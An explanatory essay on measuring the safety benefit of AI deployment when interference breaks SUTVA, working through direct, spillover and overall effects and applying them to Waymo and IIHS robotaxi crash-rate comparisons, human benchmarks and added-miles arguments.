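# Measuring the safety benefit of AI deployment when people change their behaviour around it

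## What a comparison of treated and untreated cases assumes

The safety benefit of an AI system is the harm that would have happened without it but does not happen with it. Nobody can observe this directly, because no city or courtroom goes through the same year both with and without the system. Evaluators instead compare cases where the system is used with cases where it is not. A company that runs robotaxis (driverless ride-hailing vehicles that operate within a set area) compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers. A court that shows judges an algorithmic risk score for some defendants compares those cases with the ones where the judge had no score.

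A comparison of treated and untreated cases assumes that the untreated cases show what would have happened without the system. But the system may affect those cases too. Human drivers who share a city with robotaxis may drive differently because of them, and a judge who sees risk scores in some cases may be influenced by them when deciding cases without scores. If that happens, the estimated benefit can be too high or too low.

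Statisticians developed most of the theory for vaccines and social programmes, where treating one person clearly affects the people around them. The theory applies to AI systems with little change.

### Potential outcomes and SUTVA

A unit could be a patient, a defendant or a mile of driving. Its treatment, z, is 1 if it gets the system and 0 if it doesn't. Each unit has two potential outcomes, y(1) and y(0), and the effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference between them. Only one of the two happens, so nobody can calculate the effect for a single unit. But if treatment is assigned at random, the treated and untreated groups are alike on average, and the gap between their average outcomes (the "difference in means") estimates the average effect.

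Writing y(1) and y(0) assumes that two potential outcomes per unit are enough. This is called the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. The statistician Donald Rubin formulated it in 1980, though its central part goes back to David Cox in 1958 (Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens, 2017, *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference*). SUTVA rules out hidden versions of the treatment and interference, in which one unit's outcome depends on whether other units get the treatment.

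The assumption that a treatment has no hidden versions still allows people's exposures to differ, according to *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, as long as the variation makes no meaningful difference to the effect. A robotaxi fleet that gets new software every few weeks would meet this assumption if the releases were about equally safe, but not if an analyst pooled the miles of a poor release with those of a good one and treated them as a single exposure.

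Interference is the bigger problem when people change their behaviour. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini, 2026) re-examines an example from outside AI, police protection in Buenos Aires after the 1994 terrorist attack on a Jewish centre. Police guarded some blocks, and researchers wanted to know how much car theft this prevented. Thieves might have moved to nearby unguarded blocks, which would make the guards look more effective than they were, or the police might have deterred theft there too, which would make the guards look less effective. In either case, the unguarded blocks are a contaminated control group, meaning an untreated group whose behaviour the treatment has changed.

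Researchers often assume, without saying so, that treating one case doesn't affect the outcomes of others. *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (Mealli and Viviens, 2025) lists five influential recent papers on this standard method of policy evaluation that never mention SUTVA, the assumption that rules out such effects, although their notation depends on it.

### Outcomes that depend on the deployment level

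When units can interfere with one another, a unit's outcome may depend on everyone's treatment. There are 2ⁿ ways to assign treatment among n units, so each unit has up to 2ⁿ potential outcomes, or 1,024 with just ten units. That is too many to work with, so analysts usually summarise everyone else's treatment in one number. Celli and colleagues write the outcome as Y(d, s), where d is the unit's own treatment and s is its exposure to the treatment of others.

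For an AI rollout, the natural choice of s is the deployment level α, the share of units in a group that get the treatment, such as the share of a city's miles that robotaxis drive. At every possible α, each unit then has an outcome y(1; α) with the system and y(0; α) without it. SUTVA is the special case in which neither outcome depends on α.

This shortcut, too, requires assuming that only the share of treated units matters, not which units are treated, and that effects in one group do not spread to another. These assumptions fit traffic only roughly. A fleet that operates only downtown has little effect on a driver who never goes there, whatever the citywide share.

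Still, there is some direct evidence that α can matter to people who don't use the technology. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator experiment with 63 drivers that varied the share of automated trucks in the surrounding traffic from 20% to 80%. The proportion of following time that drivers spent less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead fell from 28.5% at the lowest share to 18.1% at the highest. Their habits had not changed. They kept longer gaps behind trucks throughout, and the proportion of following time they spent behind a truck rose from 8% to 48%. So y(0; α) can move with α even if every human drives by the same rules as before. The participants were mostly under 30 and wore virtual-reality headsets, the experiment measured gaps rather than crashes, and the trucks'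 size may explain the longer gaps just as well as their automation. The result is therefore better evidence that the mechanism exists than of its size on real roads.

### Direct, spillover, total and overall effects

Once the notation includes α, "the effect of the system" can refer to several quantities. The biostatisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran set out the standard definitions in 2008 for an experiment that randomises whole groups to deployment levels and then randomises units within each group. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* (Jia, Boyer and colleagues, 2025) restates them for vaccines.

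In a group at deployment level α, the average outcome is Ȳ(1; α) for treated units, Ȳ(0; α) for untreated units, and Ȳ(α) for the whole group. The outcome is a harm, such as a crash or an infection, so a positive effect means harm avoided. The old deployment level is α and the new one is α′.

- The direct effect, DE(α) = Ȳ(0; α) − Ȳ(1; α), is the difference treatment makes to a unit while the treatment of everyone else stays fixed.
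- The spillover effect (also called the indirect effect), IE(α, α′) = Ȳ(0; α) − Ȳ(0; α′), is the change in an untreated unit's outcome when the deployment level around it changes.
- The total effect, TE(α, α′) = Ȳ(0; α) − Ȳ(1; α′), compares an untreated unit at the old level with a treated unit at the new one.
- The overall effect, OE(α, α′) = Ȳ(α) − Ȳ(α′), is the change in the average outcome of everyone, treated and untreated together.

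A claim that robotaxis crash less than people do is about the direct effect. A claim that the city is safer for having them is about the overall effect. (Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* has a safety test of each kind.)

The total effect is the sum of the other two unit-level effects: TE(α, α′) = DE(α′) + IE(α, α′). For a rollout that starts from nothing, Hudgens and Halloran showed that the overall effect is a weighted average, in which the treated share experiences the total effect and everyone else the spillover:

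OE(0, α′) = α′ · TE(0, α′) + (1 − α′) · IE(0, α′)

Substituting the formula for the total effect gives something simpler:

OE(0, α′) = α′ · DE(α′) + IE(0, α′)

The direct effect counts only in proportion to the deployment level, which is small early in a rollout, while the spillover effect counts in full. A change in human driving too small for drivers to notice can therefore outweigh a large benefit per robotaxi mile.

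### A city where robotaxis drive 2% of the miles

Suppose a city's vehicles cover 1,000 million miles a year. Human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles and robotaxis have 0.8. With no robotaxis, the city has 4,000 injury crashes a year.

Now robotaxis replace human drivers on 2% of the miles, or 20 million. They have 16 crashes on miles where humans would have had 80. Human drivers cover the other 980 million miles and have 3,920 crashes. The city's total falls to 3,936, 64 fewer than before.

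That assumes human drivers drive exactly as they did before. If the presence of robotaxis makes them 1% worse, their crash rate rises to 4.04, they have about 3,959 crashes on their own miles, and the city avoids only about 25 crashes. If they get 1% better, the city avoids about 103. If they get more than about 1.6% worse (64 in 3,920), the city has more crashes than it had before the robotaxis came.

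| Change in human driving | Human crashes per million miles | Crashes in the city | Crashes avoided | How much safer the robotaxi looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 3.96 | 3,897 | 103 | 79.8% |
| None | 4.00 | 3,936 | 64 | 80.0% |
| 1% worse | 4.04 | 3,975 | 25 | 80.2% |
| 1.63% worse | 4.07 | 4,000 | 0 | 80.3% |
| 3% worse | 4.12 | 4,054 | −54 | 80.6% |

The last column shows the usual comparison of the fleet's crash rate with that of the human drivers around it. The result is about 80% in every row, even though the effect on the city ranges from 103 crashes avoided to 54 extra. The small differences between rows are in the wrong direction, because the robotaxi looks better as human drivers get worse.

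In the table row where humans get 1% worse, the direct effect is 4.04 − 0.8 = 3.24 crashes per million miles, the spillover effect is 4 − 4.04 = −0.04, and the total effect is 4 − 0.8 = 3.2. The overall effect is 0.02 × 3.24 − 0.04 = 0.0248 per million miles. Over 1,000 million miles, the direct part avoids 64.8 crashes and the spillover adds 40, so the net reduction is about 25, as in the table.

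An analyst who had only the fleet's crash rate and the current human rate would multiply the gap between them by the fleet's miles and conclude that the fleet had avoided 65 crashes. Jia and colleagues describe Covid-19 studies that made a similar calculation, multiplying the direct effect of vaccination by the number of people vaccinated. Those studies treated the result as a lower bound because vaccination also protects the unvaccinated. In simulations by Jia and colleagues, the bound held when vaccine efficacy, transmission and fatality stayed constant, but it could fail when transmission or fatality rose over time. There is a good biological reason to expect vaccination to help other people, but an analyst can't assume that the fleet makes human drivers safer.

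The break-even point, the increase in human drivers' crash rate that would wipe out the benefit, depends heavily on the share of miles that robotaxis drive. It equals α(1 − r)/(1 − α), where α is that share and r is the robotaxi crash rate as a fraction of the human rate (0.2 here). The break-even increase is about 0.4% when robotaxis drive 0.5% of the miles, and nearly 9% when they drive 10%. The benefit is therefore easiest to wipe out when fleets are small if people react mainly to the novelty of robotaxis, but a larger fleet does not protect it in this way if the reaction grows in proportion to the number of robotaxis.

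The city's total crash count is a poor way to detect the benefit. If crashes happen independently, a yearly total of 4,000 typically varies by about 63 through chance alone, which is about as large as the entire benefit of 64 fewer crashes. But chance is very unlikely to explain why the fleet had 16 crashes where humans would have had 80. The rate comparison is popular partly because it gives a clear answer with the data people have.

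In the example, total miles stay fixed, so every robotaxi mile replaces a human one. Real robotaxis also drive empty between passengers, and some of their riders might otherwise have taken a bus. The example also counts each crash once, under one kind of vehicle, but a real collision between a robotaxi and a human-driven car can count towards the crash rates of both. Finally, the robotaxi's rate stays at 0.8 however humans drive, which is probably generous, because worse drivers would presumably hit robotaxis more often too.

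### What a difference in means estimates

A difference in means compares treated and untreated units from the same group at the same time. In the city, it compares Ȳ(1; 0.02) with Ȳ(0; 0.02) and doesn't use Ȳ(0; 0), the crash rate of a city with no robotaxis. It therefore estimates the direct effect at the current deployment level, which is 3.24 in the row where humans get 1% worse. Estimating any of the other effects requires an outcome from a second deployment level. For the overall effect, Jia and colleagues say this takes at least two groups that do not interact, one at each level.

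Randomisation doesn't fix this. Sobel (2006), in *What do randomized studies of housing mobility demonstrate?*, considered experiments that moved families to new neighbourhoods. Sobel showed that, under interference, the difference in means is the programme's effect on those who got it minus its effect on those who did not. Sobel warned that a researcher who overlooks this can easily conclude that a treatment helps people when it harms all of them.

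A comparison of crash rates can make an automated fleet look beneficial even when it has made driving more dangerous for everyone. Suppose the fleet disrupted traffic so badly that the human crash rate rose from 4 to 5, while the fleet's own rate was 4.4. Every mile in the city would be more dangerous than before, but the fleet would still look 12% safer than human drivers. These numbers are deliberately unrealistic, but no one could detect the problem from the comparison alone.

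Difference-in-differences, the usual way to use data from before the rollout, subtracts the untreated group's change over time from the treated group's change. Mealli and Viviens show that under interference this gives the total effect on the treated minus the spillover effect on the untreated, without identifying either effect separately. A result of zero can mean that the treatment did nothing, or that it helped (or hurt) both groups equally. A positive result, on an outcome where more is better, can mean that the treatment helped both groups, hurt both, or helped one and hurt the other. Learning more about either effect requires extra assumptions about how outcomes would have changed without the treatment or about the form of the interference.

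Sävje and colleagues reasonably see interference as less of a problem. They define an expected average treatment effect as the effect of changing one unit's treatment while everyone else's stays as the experiment assigned it, averaged over all units and all the assignments the experiment could have produced. In large samples the ordinary estimators get close to this quantity even if nobody knows who interferes with whom, provided the interference is limited enough. Older studies that wrongly assumed no interference may therefore still be valid estimates of this narrower effect, although their margins of error may be wrong. The ordinary estimators do not give the "all-or-nothing" effect, which is the difference between treating everyone and treating no one. Sävje and colleagues cite a proof that no estimator can reliably recover it under conditions like theirs.

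A small example from the same paper shows why the limit on interference matters. Suppose every unit's outcome equals the number of treated units. Treating one more unit raises that unit's own outcome by 1, so the expected average treatment effect is 1. But if the experimenter always treats exactly 50 units, every unit, treated or not, has an outcome of 50, and the difference in means is always zero. City traffic also breaks the formal condition if every driver responds to the citywide share of robotaxis. The difference in means is probably still close to the direct effect in that case, because one extra robotaxi mile barely changes the share. But anyone who wants to know the effect on the whole city needs a different quantity from the direct effect.

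A regulator deciding whether a fleet may grow needs a different quantity, the effect of a small increase in deployment. Hu, Li and Wager (2021), in *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference*, prove that when a trial assigns each unit by an independent coin flip, this effect equals the average direct effect plus an average indirect effect, which adds up what one unit's treatment does to all the others. In the city, suppose human driving gets worse in proportion to deployment and is 1% worse at 2% deployment. Moving another million miles to robotaxis then avoids 3.24 crashes directly but causes 1.96 by making human driving worse, for a net gain of 1.28. The rate comparison would overstate this gain by a factor of two and a half.

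The sum holds only for small changes in the chance of treatment. For larger changes, such as the increase from 20% to 50% used as an example in *Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (2026), the analyst has to compare the two policies directly.

### Three routes for human behaviour

These numbers can reflect the behaviour of the person who uses the system, of bystanders, and of a decision-maker who handles both treated and untreated cases.

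The least obvious problem is that a system can change how its users behave. With partial automation, where the car steers and controls its speed while a human driver must supervise, the driver may pay less attention. If that happens only while the system is on, it is part of the system's effect, and a fair comparison should include it. But if the habit persists, the same person also drives worse with the system off, which distorts the comparison because those miles serve as the control. A driver in the first week with the system and the same driver a year later may also amount to two versions of the treatment, which SUTVA also rules out.

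Bystanders are the motorists, cyclists and pedestrians around an automated vehicle who did not choose to use the system. The city example concerns only them. Their response is uncertain even for something as basic as following distance. *Graph-Regularized Synthetic Control for Stable Counterfactual Estimation under Donor Redundancy* (2026) describes it as still unclear whether the mere presence of an automated vehicle changes how nearby human drivers follow one another. The paper tests this with recordings from the robotaxi company Waymo, examining pairs of human-driven cars from the moment an automated vehicle comes into the follower's view.

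A decision-maker who handles both treated and untreated cases links them, even when the cases are otherwise unrelated. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, one judge saw a risk score for defendants with even case numbers and no score for those with odd ones. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model the judge's responsiveness, the probability of following algorithmic advice that conflicts with the judge's own view, as dependent on earlier cases. They prove that SUTVA then fails, because the decision about one defendant depends on whether previous defendants had a score. A judge who gets a score only half the time may learn to ignore it, or may start to guess the score when none is given.

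## How robotaxi crash rates are compared with those of human drivers

Most of the public evidence on robotaxi safety in the United States comes from two comparisons. Waymo produces one itself and publishes it on its Safety Impact Data Hub, with figures up to June 2026. The other is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit research body that car insurers fund. Both compare Waymo's crashes per mile with those of human drivers in the same places. Both find, on good evidence, that Waymo's cars crash far less than people do. Neither measures whether people drive differently because the robotaxis are there.

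### Counting the fleet's crashes and miles

Data on the fleet's crashes come from reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Since 2021, a Standing General Order has required companies that operate automated vehicles to report their crashes, including many that a driver would not report to the police. Until June 2025, any property damage made a crash reportable. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the press release for the study, gives the example of a car that scrapes its underside as it turns into a parking lot. Waymo estimates that neither vehicle's speed changed by even 1 mph in 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

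Human drivers don't report most minor crashes, so the result of a comparison can depend on which crashes it counts. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used records from a state regulator to compare early driverless cars in San Francisco with human Uber drivers. It found 14.1 crashes per million miles for Waymo, slightly fewer than the 15.5 for the Uber drivers. But Waymo had driven only about a million driverless miles there, so its rate came from roughly 14 crashes, and the measure gave minor crashes the same weight as those that caused serious injuries.

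Waymo now focuses on crashes serious enough that both kinds of records include most of them. It counts crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag deployed, and crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. For the last group, it requests the police report and uses the officer's grading of the injury. An injury to anyone inside or outside the Waymo counts, regardless of fault.

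Minor crashes have since become even harder to compare. Under new federal rules that took effect on June 16, 2025, operators no longer have to report an injury-free crash with $1,000 or less in damage, unless it involved only one vehicle or the automated vehicle hit the other vehicle (Waymo, 2025). The data can therefore leave out crashes in which a human driver lightly bumps a robotaxi from behind, and these are one of the first places where a change in human driving might show up.

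Waymo also publishes its mileage, though no rule requires it to. IIHS notes that other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their driverless crash rates.

Crash rates for both robotaxis and human drivers are measured in crashed vehicles per mile. If two human drivers each go 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. Because police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, comparing a robotaxi fleet's crashed vehicles per mile with human crashes per mile would make the fleet look nearly twice as bad as it is.

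### Building the human benchmark

The fleet's crash rate is compared with a human benchmark, which is the crash rate of human drivers. Waymo's researchers describe their method in several papers, including Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covers 56.7 million driverless miles and eleven groups of crash types. They start with state records of police-reported crashes and official estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where Waymo operates. They include only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road the fleet mainly uses, which excludes freeways, and divide the number of crashed vehicles by the miles driven.

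Police records miss many crashes, even when someone is hurt. NHTSA estimates that drivers don't report 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the recorded number by 0.68, which raises it by about 47%. The 32% figure is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ from place to place.

The correction increases Waymo's measured advantage but doesn't account for most of it. Without the correction, the human injury rate used in Waymo's latest figures would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower. Waymo makes no correction for airbag crashes, and it still has 82% fewer of those than human drivers.

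The last step adjusts for where the fleet drives. Suppose human drivers have 8 injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving in the centre. Their average is 3.2. For a fleet that does four-fifths of its driving in the centre, a fair benchmark is 6.8. Waymo makes this adjustment by dividing the map into small cells and weighting the human crash rate in each cell by the miles its own cars drive there. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

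The benchmark includes everyone on the road, including drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo defends this because its cars drive in that same traffic. But including old cars could make Waymo's fleet look safer only because it is newer. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that covered 25 million miles and used insurance claims instead of police reports. Bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars, and 90% lower than for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Newer cars therefore seem to explain very little of the gap.

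### Waymo's figures through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They had 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark for human drivers over the same distance. That is 841 fewer, which works out to about 183 crashes instead of 1,024.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
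|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's crash rate doesn't vary much between cities, but the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but nearly 60% of the injury crashes Waymo calculates it avoided. An error in the San Francisco benchmark would therefore affect the overall result more than an error in any other city's, but even if the true benchmark there were half as high, the overall reduction would still be about 76%.

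Waymo had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about 3 instead of 58. A count this small could be low by chance, but even if Waymo's underlying rate were three times as high, the reduction would still be about 84%. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

The reduction also depends heavily on the type of crash. These are the injury crashes in the largest categories:

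| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
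| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers, but nearly half of Waymo's.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found a broadly similar pattern without using mileage. Jang had a language model sort the operators' written accounts of crashes into federal crash types, then compared the mix with that in a national sample of human crashes. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between a fifth and a little over half as large, depending on the definitions. Crashes in which one car turns across another's path were similarly underrepresented. A mix of crash types can't show that robotaxis crash less often, but this comparison would hold even if Waymo's mileage figures were wrong.

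Jang also found that in 52% of driverless crashes the robotaxi was empty, so it had no occupants to injure. Among fairly severe crashes, 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, compared with 44% when the robotaxi had passengers and 66% for human drivers. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap in how often a crash causes injury. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that deploy an airbag have fallen about as much as crashes that injure someone. On this argument, the cars have fewer hard collisions, and empty seats can't explain most of the benefit.

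### The IIHS study

The IIHS researchers wanted to compare the fleet with ordinary police records, including crashes that only damaged property. They took the federal reports from all operators for 2021 to 2024 and removed hundreds of duplicates, as well as incidents where the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or no real crash took place. This left 736 crashes.

They then judged from each account whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. A deployed airbag was enough to count, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene was not. By this standard, 159 of the crashes, or 22%, were at least possibly police-reportable. Waymo had 89 of those, including 64 with no human driver.

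Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in the period, so 64 crashes come to about 1.3 per million miles. That is 68% below the human rate, so the human rate was about 4 per million miles. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, nearly the same as Waymo's own figure.

The weak point is the judgement about what a reasonable person would report. Jang reports that the police were involved in 16% of the crashes that IIHS coded as not reportable. The operators' written accounts are also incomplete. When Jang used the language model to apply a similar standard, the model rejected 47% of the crashes for which the operator had named a police agency elsewhere on the form, almost always because the written account did not mention the police. The true number of police-reportable crashes could therefore well be higher than 64, but it would have to be about 200 for Waymo to do no better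 than human drivers, which seems very unlikely.

The study is also not fully independent of Waymo, since both comparisons use Waymo's mileage and the accounts Waymo files with the regulator. IIHS does not think the current system is good enough to monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues call their method unsustainable, because people can't keep reading every report as fleets grow.

### Why San Francisco looks so different

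IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had only begun limited operation there in 2024 and the sample was small. The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss, because San Francisco is Waymo's best large city in another comparison.

The two sources probably differ mainly because they count different crashes. IIHS includes crashes that only damaged property, while Waymo's headline figures exclude them. Waymo says California police data systematically miss property-damage crashes. If police record few of these crashes involving human drivers, while IIHS counts those involving robotaxis from federal reports, human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo gave this as a reason when it stopped showing police-reported crashes on its web page in June 2025. The explanation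 favours Waymo, but it is supported by the fact that the two sources agree almost perfectly on injury crashes.

It can't be the whole explanation, because in Los Angeles, which is also in California, IIHS found a slightly larger reduction than Waymo did. San Francisco police may record fewer minor crashes than Los Angeles police do.

Adjusting for the streets robotaxis drive on may also matter. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, or about 4.6 before the correction for unreported crashes. Even the lower figure is more than the roughly 4 police-reported crashes of every kind that the IIHS figures imply for human drivers across all four cities. Teoh and colleagues say they used regional mileage data, and they do not mention in their abstract any reweighting towards the dense streets where robotaxis mostly drive. Without that reweighting, the human rate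 would be too low for a fair comparison, probably most of all in a city whose streets vary a lot.

The IIHS data also end earlier, covering about 50 million miles through the end of 2024, while most of Waymo's 271 million miles came later, so the cars may have improved. With only 64 crashes across four cities, chance could also account for part of the difference. The 35% figure is a reason to doubt that Waymo prevents minor crashes as effectively as serious ones, but it doesn't contradict the 90% reduction in injury crashes.

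### Crashes without contact

Waymo's comparison includes crashes in which a car runs into a stopped robotaxi, but leaves out crashes in which the robotaxi touches nothing. For example, if a robotaxi stops somewhere unexpected, and a driver swerves around it and hits a car in the next lane, Waymo doesn't count the crash.

Waymo excludes crashes in which its vehicle made no contact, because police records don't list such vehicles. The human benchmark therefore also omits drivers who cause a crash, for example by stopping badly, but aren't hit themselves. Counting these crashes only for robotaxis would be unfair to the fleet. I think the exclusion is right for comparing crash rates, but it means the comparison omits crashes that robotaxis cause without being hit, which are one of the main ways they could make a city more dangerous.

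If the human data come from the same years, a crash between two human drivers reacting to a robotaxi raises the human crash rate, which makes the robotaxi look slightly better. The federal order covers some crashes that involve no contact with the automated vehicle, but only when someone notices the connection and alleges that the vehicle contributed.

Relatively few hidden crashes would cancel the benefit. On the IIHS figures, human drivers would have had about 200 crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles, so the fleet avoided about 136. A collision between two human drivers counts as two crashed vehicles, so 68 extra collisions of this kind, or one for every 735,000 driverless miles, would leave the total unchanged. Neither source shows any sign that so many happened, but neither method would have detected them.

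### Rear-end crashes

Rear-end crashes are more informative, because they involve contact and usually happen when the car behind fails to stop. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human-driven cars did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

The first number mainly reflects how the software drives, and the second depends partly on the driver behind. A fall of 40% is evidence against the simple claim that robotaxis get rear-ended more often than human drivers because they brake strangely. Presumably a car that brakes early and smoothly gives the driver behind more time. But a single rate can't show whether the fall combines a larger benefit from smooth driving with some harm from surprising stops, or from drivers who pay less attention behind a robotaxi.

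Jang addressed the same question using the ratio of striking to being struck in rear-end crashes. Among human drivers the ratio is 1, since each such crash has one of each. For driverless cars it was 0.12, with a margin of error from 0.05 to 0.23. The IIHS figures give a similar ratio of about 0.15 (0.09 divided by 0.60).

The method assumes that a vehicle gets struck in proportion to how much it drives. If robotaxis brake abruptly and so get hit more often, the ratio makes them seem to strike others less often than they do. Jang checked whether robotaxis were stopped unusually often when hit from behind. They were stopped 52% of the time, against 65% for human-driven cars, and Jang takes this as a sign that the data don't have this problem. I don't find this very reassuring, because a car that brakes sharply may well still be moving when the car behind hits it.

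### Whether the benchmark years overlap with deployment

If robotaxis change how people drive, it matters whether the human benchmark dates from before or after the robotaxis arrived. IIHS used human crashes from the same areas and years as the fleet's, so its benchmark falls entirely within the deployment period. Waymo's data files were labelled "2022benchmark" in every release from September 2024 to September 2025, and the company says its 2026 figures use the benchmarks in its published papers, so they probably still use 2022 data. According to IIHS, Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded to San Francisco in 2022. It reached Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. Its benchmark therefore overlaps with deployment in Phoenix and San Francisco but predates it in Los Angeles and Austin.

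Comparing robotaxi crash rates with human data from the same years estimates the direct effect at the current deployment level. Using human data from before the rollout instead estimates the total effect, provided nothing else about driving has changed since. That is a strong assumption, because roads, cars, policing and drivers' habits all change over several years. Comparing robotaxis with an old benchmark would credit them with beating a crash rate that may be out of date.

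Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect would give the spillover onto human drivers, but the two published comparisons can't be used for this. They include different crashes, and their results for San Francisco differ by 55 percentage points for reasons that have little to do with behaviour.

However, the overlap hardly affects the main results. Human drivers covered 222 billion miles in the IIHS areas and Waymo covered 50 million, about 0.02% of the total. Even if the robotaxis had raised every human driver's crash rate by 1%, the 68% reduction would have been about 67.7% when measured against drivers unaffected by them. The effect could be larger on the streets where robotaxis concentrate, and a benchmark reweighted towards those streets would include more of it. Human driving would have to change enormously to account for the whole of a 68% or 82% reduction.

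Because this share is so small, a very small rise in human drivers' crash rate would cancel the fleet's benefit. The rise needed is 0.015% on the IIHS figures, compared with about 1.6% in the earlier city example.

### City totals and added miles

Critics of Waymo's claims point out that the cities where it operates have not become noticeably safer. Streetsblog's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* cites figures from two of them. In San Francisco, traffic injuries rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and deaths from 26 to 27. In Phoenix, pedestrian deaths rose from 80 in 2019 to 109 in 2023.

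The article gives the increase in San Francisco injuries as 2.6%, but 11 more injuries on a base of 2,896 is 0.4%. It also reports that Waymo's cars are involved in 92% fewer injury-causing crashes, but an earlier version of Waymo's figures gave a 92% reduction for crashes with serious injuries and 82% for all injury crashes.

Even after correction, the numbers don't support the article's conclusion. The article dates Waymo's start in San Francisco to June 2024, but according to IIHS the driverless service had expanded there in 2022, so 2023 is not a year without robotaxis. More importantly, comparing totals from before and after Waymo's arrival doesn't show what would have happened without it. Injuries might have risen or fallen by 5% in that case. The effect of a fleet this small would also be hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation in yearly totals.

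Phoenix is an even weaker example. Waymo calculates that it has avoided 87 pedestrian injury crashes in all its cities over its entire history, most of them presumably not fatal. It could not have prevented a rise of 29 pedestrian deaths a year in one city by 2023, and the rise is no evidence that its cars are dangerous to pedestrians. (By the same logic, Waymo could not have taken credit if the deaths had fallen.)

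David Zipper, who writes about transport for Bloomberg, raises a better objection in the article. He worries that robotaxis will lead people to take many more car trips or to stop using public transport. The extra driving could then cause more crashes in the city even if each mile were safer. Streetsblog cites a San Francisco congestion report that attributes about half of the growth in congestion between 2010 and 2016 to ride-hailing and considers it reasonable to expect something similar from robotaxis. The article also puts public transport at 95% safer than other vehicles, so switching from a bus to a robotaxi probably adds risk.

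In response, Anthony Perez, a policy manager at Waymo, told Streetsblog that the company wants to get people out of their personal cars. Waymo argues on its web page that because it prevents more than 80% of serious crashes, it would have to increase overall driving by more than 80% to cause a net increase in such crashes, which it considers unrealistic. It also cites studies in which shared automated vehicles reduce total driving.

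Waymo's effect on a city's injury crashes depends on the share, s, of its own miles that replace miles someone would otherwise have driven, so the 80% argument is wrong as stated. By Waymo's figures, each million robotaxi miles removes 3.77 × s injury crashes by human drivers and adds 0.67 by robotaxis. The two balance when s is 0.67/3.77, or about 18%. If more than about 82% of the fleet's miles are additional, the city gets more injury crashes.

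If a fleet drives 2% of a city's miles, total driving has to rise by only about 1.6% to reach that point. Waymo is therefore mistaken to use an 80% rise in citywide traffic as the threshold.

Even so, the corrected threshold is fairly easy for Waymo to meet. If half of its miles are empty and half of its passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home, only a quarter of its miles replace human driving. Waymo would still avoid a net 0.27 or so injury crashes per million miles, compared with the 3.1 that the rate comparison implies. Added miles alone are therefore unlikely to make the service harmful overall, but they could easily cancel most of its safety benefit. Waymo claims that its service takes cars off the road, but Streetsblog reports that it offered no proof. Data on what its passengers would have done instead would make the claim more convincing. The studies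 of shared vehicles don't provide this evidence, because Waymo itself describes its present service as comparable to human ride-hailing.

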